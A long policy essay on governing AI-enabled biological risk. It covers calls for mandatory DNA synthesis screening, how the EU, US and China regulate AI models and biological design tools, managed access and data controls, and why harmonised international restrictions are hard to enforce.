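On 3 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined scientists, security officials and DNA suppliers in an open letter calling for compulsory screening in the United States. The biotechnology magazine GEN gives the date in *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, provides the full text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

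The signatories asked Congress to make suppliers and machine manufacturers check sequences and verify customers before shipping. They also wanted suppliers to record orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the initial checks. They urged Congress to act before its session ended, and suggested that states consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

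The letter asked for a law regulating DNA suppliers and machine manufacturers, although Semafor described it as a call for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons. The signatories cited AI as the reason for urgency, but the law would add no duties for AI developers. A sceptic could reasonably object that the three chief executives had asked Congress to regulate an industry other than their own.

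Leaders of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, which weakens that objection. The signatories called the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed" and said that the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI. They included Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism about claims of rapid AI progress. Google DeepMind later asked for both a federal safety framework for frontier AI and the passage of S. 3741, according to AI News (2026).

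Opponents of compulsory screening had already offered an alternative in H.R. 3029, a House bill to support voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says the bill would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Voluntary standards are easier to change and cost companies less. But suppliers have had them for two decades, and a 2025 study cited by IFP suggested that many had still shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed the study's methods, though IFP says several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

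Another worry is that large suppliers favour regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorse S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. They have a commercial interest, since companies that already pay for screening would benefit if their competitors had to pay too. AEI argues that uniform standards can prevent large companies from shaping the rules in their own favour, and points to free screening tools. This argument is persuasive for sequence checks, but small suppliers may still struggle with customer checks and audits.

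Supporters also disagree about state laws. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, a supplier's chief executive who signed the letter argues that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. The executive praises California for considering similar requirements in Assembly Bill 1864, but wants one federal standard with audits and penalties. State laws might still put useful pressure on Congress, particularly if suppliers come to prefer one national rule to several local ones.

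### Keeping the standard up to date

Researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they had found gaps in the software that suppliers use to screen orders, and screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared. The companies could move quickly because they only had to change software. National bodies must agree on any change to an ISO standard, and they normally review each standard every five years. Changing a law can take even longer.

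A standard should contain the duties that change slowly, such as checking every order and keeping records, while a technical body updates the sequence list and the tests. The American policy of November 2026 broadly follows this division. The White House plans to review the policy at least every four years, while NIST maintains the list and tests screening programs. S. 3741 would require a review at least every two years and a faster way to add new sequences provisionally.

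Better software may eventually judge a sequence by what it does rather than by how closely it resembles a known danger. Google DeepMind describes this as an open technical challenge, according to AI News. Until it is solved, a year-old certificate is weak evidence of how well a supplier's software works now. Hindustan Times suggests giving certificates expiry dates and retesting the tools as methods change. It also recommends separate agencies for helping suppliers comply and for grading them.

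### Who pays

Checking sequences is now cheap because suppliers can use free software, though they still have to connect it to their ordering systems, pay staff to assess flagged orders and keep records that an auditor can read. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

A supplier that screens its orders may hold one up for review while a less careful competitor ships the same day. The European Commission recognises this disadvantage in its analysis for the Biotech Act. The benefits of screening go to everyone who avoids an outbreak, and nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. A supplier therefore has little commercial reason to screen unless its customers demand it or the law requires it.

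IFP cites British estimates that compulsory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. These estimates depend on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood, both of which are very uncertain. But if the estimates are even roughly right, there is a good case for public funding of screening, particularly for smaller suppliers.

Much of the common infrastructure now depends on donors. Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, a goal its staff repeated in November 2026 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A donor can pay to develop a free tool, but suppliers will need someone to maintain it after the grant ends. Governments have not fully solved this problem either, since NIST's new duties are "subject to the availability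 of funding". Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer quoted by 王, says NIST has much to do in little time and doesn't know whether the money will arrive.

### One order across a border

Suppose a university laboratory in Ohio uses a federal grant in November 2027 to order an 800-nucleotide gene from a supplier in Germany. The gene codes for a harmless fluorescent protein that helps researchers see what is happening inside cells.

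When a university covered by the American policy orders synthetic DNA from a German company, the policy requires it to use a certified supplier. The company has no direct duty to the American government, but it must meet the policy's conditions to make the sale. It runs the sequence through a verified program, confirms that the customer works at the university, and keeps a record until at least 2035. ISO 20688-2 applies only if the company has chosen to follow it or agreed to in a contract, and the industry protocol applies only if the company is a member. If the Biotech Act were in force at the time of the order, the company would also have duties under European law, and data protection law would govern how it handled the researcher's details.

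If Congress had passed S. 3741, the supplier would have a duty under American law too, because it sells to a customer in the United States. An American court could award damages against the supplier, though collecting the money would be harder if it had no American assets.

In the reverse case, a German laboratory without American funding buys the same gene from a supplier in Ohio. The American funding policy does not cover the purchase, and without the Biotech Act there is no EU screening rule either. Export controls can require a licence for genetic material from listed pathogens, but not for this gene. The supplier may well screen the order anyway, because it screens all its customers. S. 3741 would cover the supplier if it also sold to Americans, but the bill does not specify whether the supplier would have to screen orders from abroad. NTI wants Congress to require such screening explicitly.

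## Rules for AI models in the EU, the United States and China

AI developers have no shared international standard for biological risk, whereas DNA suppliers in different countries can follow the same ISO standard. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The American federal government relies on voluntary testing while individual states pass their own laws, and China combines guidance on AI with a strict law on biological research. None of the three has a binding rule that clearly covers specialised biological AI tools.

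### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission, which enforces these duties, describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. One of its examples is a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. The law presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold.

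Providers must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show this by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories must always assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks, and help that models give to skilled people as well as novices.

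Before putting a model on the market, a signatory identifies each risk, analyses it and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, unredacted access to its safety framework. Giving a regulator the full document goes well beyond what companies promised in Seoul, but each company still writes and justifies its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

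Companies have enough discretion to make oversight difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, points out that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare their results. Companies have also focused on testing the version that ordinary customers use, with less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which can change a model's biological risk considerably. GovAI wants companies to test these programmes too, report uplift in a standard format and state what they will do at each capability threshold.

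Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

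The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some transparency duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of an open-source model with systemic risk therefore has to do the same safety work as a company that keeps its model private.

### The United States

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

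The order does not mention biology, so a model that was excellent at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also states that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as signs of greater caution from an administration that had at first placed few restrictions on AI companies. That is a fair description of its policy on cyberattacks, but the order added nothing on biological misuse.

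Biological testing takes place under separate agreements, which are also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models from major developers before release for risks including biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The government can still impose restrictions outside these agreements, as it did later in June when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models.

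California and New York have passed binding state laws. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must address "catastrophic risks", which include expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must publish a safety framework and normally have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is largely similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

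Neither state sends inspectors to test models for biological risk, so a company's duties depend largely on how strict it makes its own framework. Congress could override the states' laws. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team would check that the controls worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check again. An independent board committee would receive both sets of findings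 and make sure the company fixed any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord adds no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method, so each of the six companies could test for biological risk differently. The outside audit still improves on the G7's Hiroshima reports, which are unaudited, and it covers xAI, which has not filed a Hiroshima report. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, skipping an audit would embarrass a company but not lead to a fine.

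### China

A national cybersecurity standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make, obtain and use biological weapons, and asked developers to leave sensitive data on such weapons out of training.

The revised framework sorts AI risks into five tiers, from low to extremely serious. The tier depends on how capable a system is and on where and how widely people use it. This test is more flexible than counting computing operations, since a small model in a sensitive laboratory could rank above a large one that writes advertisements. But the framework is guidance without penalties, and developers and regulators still have to decide how much biological capability belongs in each tier.

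China has separate binding rules for AI and biology. Companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules since 2023, and many must pass a security assessment. These rules exclude research systems that the public cannot use and focus on content rather than scientific capability.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, applies to laboratories and divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only legally established organisations in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must get approval or register it. Buyers of certain equipment and biological materials must be traceable. An organisation that carries out prohibited work can be fined 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if it made a large profit. It is unclear whether training an AI model on pathogen data counts as biotechnology research. If it does, China already has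 a licensing system for the riskiest biological models; otherwise, the law applies only when someone takes a design the model produced into the laboratory.

### Where the rules fail to match

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce CBRN and other risks | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
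| US order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capability | None; early government access is voluntary | National Security Agency decides which models are covered | None |
| California's SB-53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | State officials, mostly after the event | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Signature | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | Auditor working with the company | None |
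| China's AI framework | Setting, capability and scale of use | Recommended safeguards, including limits on training data | Nobody in particular | None |
| China's Biosecurity Law | Risk level of the biological work | Approval or registration; traceable purchases | Government departments | Fines, including 1–10 million yuan for prohibited work |

A general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face different rules in each place. The EU would presume that it had systemic risk, but it would fall below California's threshold, which is more than three times higher. The American order would cover it only if it was good at hacking, and its tier in China would depend partly on who used it and for what. The developer could follow the strictest rules everywhere, as many DNA suppliers may do, or avoid them by delaying the model's release in Europe.

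Expert views differ less than the laws do. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that AI could help malicious people build known biological agents and could make more harmful ones possible. Its signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside American and European scientists. They signed as individuals and called for governance and technical safeguards, but did not propose a threshold.

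### Biological AI tools

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological AI tools as a separate problem from general-purpose models. One reason to do so is that a threshold based on computing power can catch every large chatbot but miss a fairly small biological model. Such a model can be powerful if it has the right data, as *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times points out, citing the AI-designed viruses from Stanford and the Arc Institute.

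The best-studied example is ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that predict and design proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

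Even a concerned regulator would struggle to apply the AI Act to a protein model such as ESM3. The Commission can treat a model as having systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model. The Act requires such models to have "significant generality" but does not define the term. In its guidelines, the Commission looks for more than 10²³ training operations and an ability to generate language, and it gives models of physical systems as an example of what the category excludes. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all of them concern proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

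An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the AI Office could solve this without a new law, by clarifying that protein sequences count as language. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow exceptions for models that show generality in other ways. Qureshi and colleagues add that the Act's criteria for designating models mention biological sequences. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the criteria apply to models that already count as general-purpose, and legislators may have been thinking of a chatbot that can also read DNA.

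Even on a generous reading, the Act would probably not cover the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, but EvolutionaryScale reported that figure for its largest model, which has 98 billion parameters. The downloadable one has 1.4 billion. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of pieces of training data and then by six, which gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ for one pass through the 771 billion pieces in the dataset. The developer would have needed about fifteen passes to reach the Commission's threshold. EvolutionaryScale keeps the larger models on its own servers behind safety filters, so the Act might apply to a version whose use is controlled but not to the downloadable one, which has no such controls.

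The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Some of the others may be too weak or too specialised to need them. But many developers are university teams with no compliance department, and no regulator asks them to assess whether their tools need safeguards.

### Managed access and limits on data

Under managed access, a developer keeps a model on its own servers or gives the weights only to people it has checked. Most tools could stay open, with users checked only for the few tools whose misuse would be most serious. To use one of these, a scientist might have to show an institutional affiliation and describe a project, much as customers do when they order DNA from a dangerous virus.

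Many scientists dislike restrictions on access to biological AI models. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website that limited what they could do. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, arguing that other researchers could not test or reproduce the work. The company released the code that November and began giving the weights to academics who applied. Google had commercial as well as biosecurity reasons for the original limits, which made them harder to defend.

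Other objections are practical. A laboratory may not want to send unpublished data to someone else's server. University teams would have to pay for hosting and find people to review applications, and applicants from little-known institutions in poorer countries might wait longest. A shared service paid for by research funders, with published criteria and an appeals process, would solve much of this, but it would not make the weights safe once an approved user had copied them.

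The alternative is to control the data that models learn from. In February 2026, researchers proposed "biosecurity data levels" in *Science*, based on the safety levels used for laboratories. Most biological data would remain open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small set that could teach a model what makes a pathogen more dangerous. China's framework recommends something similar in general terms.

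Critics object that vaccine developers need some of the same data and that nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Outsiders have also been able to restore part of an ability that Evo 2's developers tried to leave out. These objections are strongest against restricting old data, because a funder can decide how to store the results of new experiments before anyone publishes them.

### One model, three countries

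Suppose a university team in California trains a 1.4-billion-parameter protein-design model and posts the weights on a public website, and laboratories in Germany and China download them.

The Californian team has no duty under SB-53, because training its model took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The June order is voluntary and concerns cyber capabilities, and the university has not signed the Accord. American export controls generally do not apply to software and technology that a developer makes freely available to everyone. The team might have promised its funder or journal to assess the risks, but that duty would come from a contract or a condition of publication.

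The AI Act can apply to a foreign developer that offers a model in the EU, even free of charge. But under the Commission's current guidelines, the Californian team's model is not a general-purpose model, so the team does not have the duties that apply to providers of such models. The German laboratory also has no duties under the Act when it uses the model for scientific research. Its obligations begin when it works with organisms, under German rules on genetic engineering and laboratory safety.

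China's generative AI rules do not apply to the Chinese laboratory because it is not offering a service to the public. China's AI framework recommends precautions. If the laboratory uses the model for high- or medium-risk biotechnology research, the Biosecurity Law requires it to seek approval or register the work. In all three jurisdictions, the duties therefore fall mainly on whoever does the experiment, and the person who made the model available has almost none.

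If the Commission reinterpreted its guidelines and designated the model, the Californian team would have to assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission could require the team to withdraw the model from the European market. Withdrawal might stop new downloads from the original page, but the German laboratory would still have its copy, and the Chinese laboratory could post its own elsewhere.

### How far open models lag behind

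General-purpose models can also become freely available soon after leading companies decide that models of similar ability need protection. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If biological ability followed the same pattern, people could download a model with a similar dangerous capability about four months after a company restricted its own, which is sooner than most legislatures can pass a law.

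The figure is an average over general abilities, however, and measures neither biological ability nor uplift. An open model could catch up in mathematics and programming but remain behind in virology, particularly if its developer left out the relevant data. The reverse is also possible. A four-month lag after Anthropic's June rating of Mythos 5 would suggest that open models reached the same level in October, but only a biological test could show whether any of them had.

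For specialised biological tools the four-month figure has little meaning, because developers release many of them openly from the start.

### Cooperation between AI institutes

National AI institutes could run such tests, and those of Britain and the United States have done so together. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before or around release, on subjects including biology. An international network of institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, includes the EU and countries such as Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Its early joint exercises covered subjects such as performance in different languages and the behaviour of AI agents, where results are easier to share than detailed findings on biological weapons.

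The institutes' approaches may become more alike because they hire the same specialists. The EU's AI Office chose SecureBio (2026), an American non-profit that had previously received a contract from CAISI, to develop biological threat evaluations. If both governments let SecureBio use the same methods, they could compare results without negotiating a treaty. But there are few such experts, and the European consortium also includes Nemesys Insights, which worked with Amazon on the uplift study of Amazon's own model. The AI Office will therefore need clear rules on conflicts of interest.

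Britain tests models but does not license them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that Britain set up its institute without regulating frontier development, and proposes a flexible regulator and defences against the misuse of biological design tools. In October 2026 the British government instead announced a new research body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, it will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as computing, model credits and trusted access to their models.

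The laboratory will first work on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It has no announced power to inspect the companies that support it. It could still help regulators by recording how scientists use models released under trusted access and which safeguards hinder their work, since GovAI found that companies test this kind of release least consistently.

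## Why harmonised restrictions are hard to enforce

A government that orders a company to withdraw an AI model cannot recall the copies that people abroad have already downloaded. DNA suppliers are easier to regulate, but a customer refused by one supplier can still try another abroad. Governments could close such gaps by adopting equivalent restrictions, but each would then have to enforce them on the companies and laboratories in its territory, which is harder than agreeing on a text.

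### Gaps in coverage

In this invented example, 50 suppliers of synthetic DNA each receive the same number of orders. Forty-five of them screen, and they catch 95% of the orders of concern they receive. If buyers pick suppliers at random, screening catches 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, of all orders of concern.

Of the 14.5% that get through, 10 percentage points come from the five suppliers that do not screen and 4.5 from mistakes by the other 45. Using better software to raise the 45 suppliers' success rate to 99% would bring the total share stopped to 89.1%. Persuading the other five to screen at the 45 suppliers' current success rate would bring it to 95%.

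But a malicious buyer has no reason to pick a supplier at random. If the buyer orders from a supplier they know does not screen, the system catches nothing. The 85.5% is therefore a reasonable guide only for careless or uninformed buyers.

IFP describes a model that simulates a malicious buyer who may give up before ordering, find a supplier that does not screen, get caught, or fail and try again. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, but security improved rapidly once the share passed 50% to 60%. The model's designers aim for 80%, though they acknowledge that nothing special happens at that number. They work for a charity that funds biosecurity projects. They provide the model only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the results depend on its assumptions.

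If the 80% target is about right, laws in the United States, China and the EU would almost meet it, because those three have roughly 70% of gene-length suppliers. The rest would have to come from other countries or from suppliers that screen voluntarily.

### The advantage of staying out

Screening protects everyone, but the suppliers that do it bear the cost. The table again uses invented numbers, here to show how this could discourage two countries, A and B, from requiring screening. Each country gains 6 points of security if both require it, but only 2 if one does, because buyers can order from the other. A country that imposes a requirement loses 3 points. If only one country has a requirement, another 2 points of sales move from its suppliers to the other country's.

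| | B requires screening | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires screening** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −3, B: 4 |
| **A does not** | A: 4, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Country A is better off without a requirement whatever country B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B has a requirement, and 0 instead of −3 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so neither country adopts a requirement and both get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had adopted one.

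A country can change this result by refusing to buy from foreign suppliers that do not screen. Suppose the screening country then keeps its sales, and a country that stays out loses 2 points of exports. If one country screens, the other now gets 3 for joining and 0 for staying out, so it does better to join. But neither country wants to go first, because screening alone still yields −1. A government with a large market and a strong fear of pandemics might go first anyway. The American rule on federally funded purchases works roughly this way.

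Cheaper checks also weaken the incentive to stay out. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, according to IFP. A human check on a new customer, at about $14, would add between 7% and 20% to a first order, while an AI-assisted check at $1.18 would add less than 2%.

AI companies have a similar problem, which Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally. Governments may also lack a strong motive to intervene. *Voluntary Weapons Control* (van der Kley, 2026) argues that states have had limited interest in regulating the technologies behind biological weapons because such weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield. Private companies now control most of the relevant DNA synthesis and AI.

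### Different lists and definitions

Two countries can pass identical laws against selling "dangerous" DNA and still enforce different rules. According to IFP, as of June 2026 no government had specified in enough detail which sequences suppliers should flag, so suppliers checked orders against different databases. A supplier that uses a long list loses legitimate customers to false alarms, but using a shorter one risks penalties if a future law is stricter.

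Classifying genetic sequences by risk is a large but manageable task. About 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause disease in people, and only a small fraction of these threaten public health on a large scale. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, scientists and officials, has classified more than 1.1 million sequences. NIST's official list will harmonise national rules only if other governments adopt it or recognise it as equivalent to their own.

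Agreement is further off for AI, where even basic terms are defined differently. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of an unofficial dialogue among experts from China, the United States, Russia and other countries, needed its own glossary because many terms had no globally agreed definition. Its definition of biosafety builds on the WHO's but also covers mistakes by AI models, such as invented facts. The same company practice could therefore comply with a biosafety rule that uses the WHO's definition and break one that uses INHR's.

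### Weak national capacity

Each country also needs people to enforce a common rule. The Global Health Security Index, which NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce with the research company Economist Impact, graded 195 countries in 2021. The average score was 38.9 out of 100, and 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

These figures are more than five years old, and the researchers relied on public information, which shows more about written rules than about how well officials apply them. The United States scored highest, at 75.9, but had one of the world's highest recorded death tolls from COVID-19.

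Enforcement capacity can also decline. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop held in March at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Participants said that several national biosecurity bodies had been closed or cut back, including the White House office that coordinated biosecurity work. Many experts thought that the United States was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. Enforcement of a harmonised restriction could therefore weaken even in a rich country that had the staff for it when it signed.

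### Software and small laboratories

Inspectors have little to look for, because someone can fine-tune an open-weight model on rented computers without telling anyone, and a small laboratory that makes a vaccine looks much like one that makes a weapon. Goldsmith points out in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that many open-source developers work under pseudonyms, without formal oversight, on an internet too large to search completely.

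Companies are easier to find, but they own only some of the relevant tools. Drug companies usually keep their biological data and software private for commercial reasons. RAND's Steph Guerra is more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A government could enforce limits on the most sensitive data through the institutions that hold it, which are fewer and easier to find than the people who download it.

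Even a model that a regulator can examine may behave differently in use. INHR recommends testing AI models together with the robots and software they can operate, because a model that seems limited on its own may be able to do more in an automated laboratory. A regulator would have to choose which of many possible combinations to test, and companies could introduce new ones afterwards.

### Secrecy

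Enforcement normally depends on evidence that others can check, but evidence about biological risk can be dangerous to publish. For example, IFP argues against voluntary screening by citing studies that the researchers left unpublished, partly to avoid revealing specific weaknesses. A legislator who doubts that voluntary screening has failed therefore has to trust people who have read the studies, most of whom already favour a law.

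Publishing the names of suppliers that screen creates a similar difficulty, because those suppliers would gain customers but malicious buyers would learn which companies to avoid. IFP would rather keep it unclear which suppliers screen. That is hard to combine with the American funding policy, which requires laboratories to buy from certified suppliers, because the laboratories need to know which suppliers qualify.

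Testing an AI model can itself create a hazard. If a model produces a design that might be dangerous, the most convincing way to prove the danger would be to make what it describes. INHR advises governments to use safe substitutes instead where this could produce a real threat. That is sensible, but a company or a rival government could then dispute the result.

Governments also keep information secret to protect their own defences. Participants at the Livermore workshop wanted the United States to publish more about biological weapons, partly to counter disinformation, but thought deciding what officials could release would take considerable work. One pointed to the State Department's reports on foreign chemical weapons as evidence that a government can inform the public without exposing classified material.

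### Rivalry and suspicion

Rival governments have reason to suspect that a restriction would bind them more tightly than others. Buchanan and colleagues report the workshop's conclusion that the Biological Weapons Convention has been unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members. The United States has publicly assessed that Russia and North Korea probably have biological weapons stockpiles, but some participants were sceptical because little public evidence confirmed this. Russia and China have accused the United States of biological warfare activities, accusations that participants regarded as disinformation.

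The same governments compete over AI. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, although it licenses some sales, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Chinese official who receives an American proposal to limit biological models may reasonably ask whether it is meant to prevent attacks or preserve an American lead.

Many developing countries are similarly suspicious of controls on biology. Iran and others have long criticised Western export restrictions for denying them equipment and materials that the Biological Weapons Convention entitles them to use for peaceful purposes. Developing countries' long wait for COVID-19 vaccines gave them little reason to rely on richer countries' goodwill. Some of these complaints also serve governments that want fewer questions about their own programmes. A control that comes with laboratory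 funding, a published reason for each refusal and a right of appeal would address the sincere complaints and make the self-serving ones harder to justify.

### Three regimes that achieved some enforcement

Other international regimes have overcome some of these obstacles, each by relying on a feature of the activity it controls.

The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials and equipment that could help a country make chemical or biological weapons. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients bought from Western companies. Its members are now 42 countries and the EU. They have no treaty, but they agree on common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each member requires exporters to apply for a licence to sell these abroad. When one member refuses a licence, it informs the others, which are supposed to consult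 it before approving essentially the same sale. A member that refuses a sale is therefore less likely to lose it to an exporter in another member country, which removes part of the incentive to stay out of the group.

Enforcement was possible because the members broadly trusted one another and because the goods had to cross a border, where customs officers could stop them. Customs officers can also stop synthetic DNA. The Group already lists genetic material from certain pathogens, and in 2021 it added some of the software used with DNA synthesis machines. Border controls mostly do not work for AI models, because a file can cross a border without a customs declaration and the Group exempts information that is already public. The trust among members also does not extend to China and Russia, the rivals whose cooperation matters most, because they are not in the Group. However, membership can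 reduce suspicion, as with India, which once criticised the Group and joined it in 2018.

The G20 supports the work of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) against money laundering. The FATF sends experts from other countries to judge whether each member's laws work, and publishes the results. Three times a year, it also updates public lists of countries with serious failings. It cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere treat customers from a listed country more warily. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that being listed reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

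The FATF's lists are effective because almost every economy needs access to foreign banks. DNA suppliers depend less on a shared network, although losing access to American and European customers would hurt them. Large AI developers depend on a few chip makers and cloud companies, which could help enforce restrictions much as banks do. University teams with small biological models need much less computing power, so restrictions enforced through those companies would hardly affect them.

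Public listing also poses a risk in biology that it does not pose in finance. A list of countries with weak DNA screening would embarrass their governments, but malicious buyers could also use it to decide where to order. Reviewers could first share their findings with a government in confidence, and publish them only if it failed to act within a fixed period.

**The Chemical Weapons Convention** has the strongest enforcement of the three. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Governments declare their weapons and the factories that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check these declarations on site. They have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of them in the United States in 2023. Members try to decide by consensus but can vote if they cannot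 agree, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention lets one government block a decision.

Chemical weapons inspections work because a militarily useful arsenal needs tonnes of material, large plants and ingredients that inspectors can measure. The chemical industry also helped to design procedures that protect trade secrets. Biological weapons do not require material or plants on that scale, because a small sample of a pathogen can be grown into a large one. Training the most capable AI models requires large data centres that inspectors could visit, but running a copy does not, and neither does training many biological AI tools.

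Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention also have limits. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons. Members voted in 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, but they could not force it to reveal what it had hidden. The treaty also allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

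### Pooling warnings between companies

RAND's strategy, published on 18 August 2026, is meant to address what no single company or inspector can see. Guerra said on RAND's podcast that the team considered disasters at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the researchers compared what different kinds of attacker could do at each stage from the first idea to a finished weapon, and examined where nine measures would slow them down.

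Guerra's team concluded that access controls might stop individuals with few resources, but that a state or a well-funded group could get around them. Deterring such attackers would mean persuading them that an attack would have greater drawbacks and achieve less. The team therefore wants governments to add detection and deterrence to access controls. It counts hospitals and disease surveillance as part of deterrence because they make an attack less likely to succeed.

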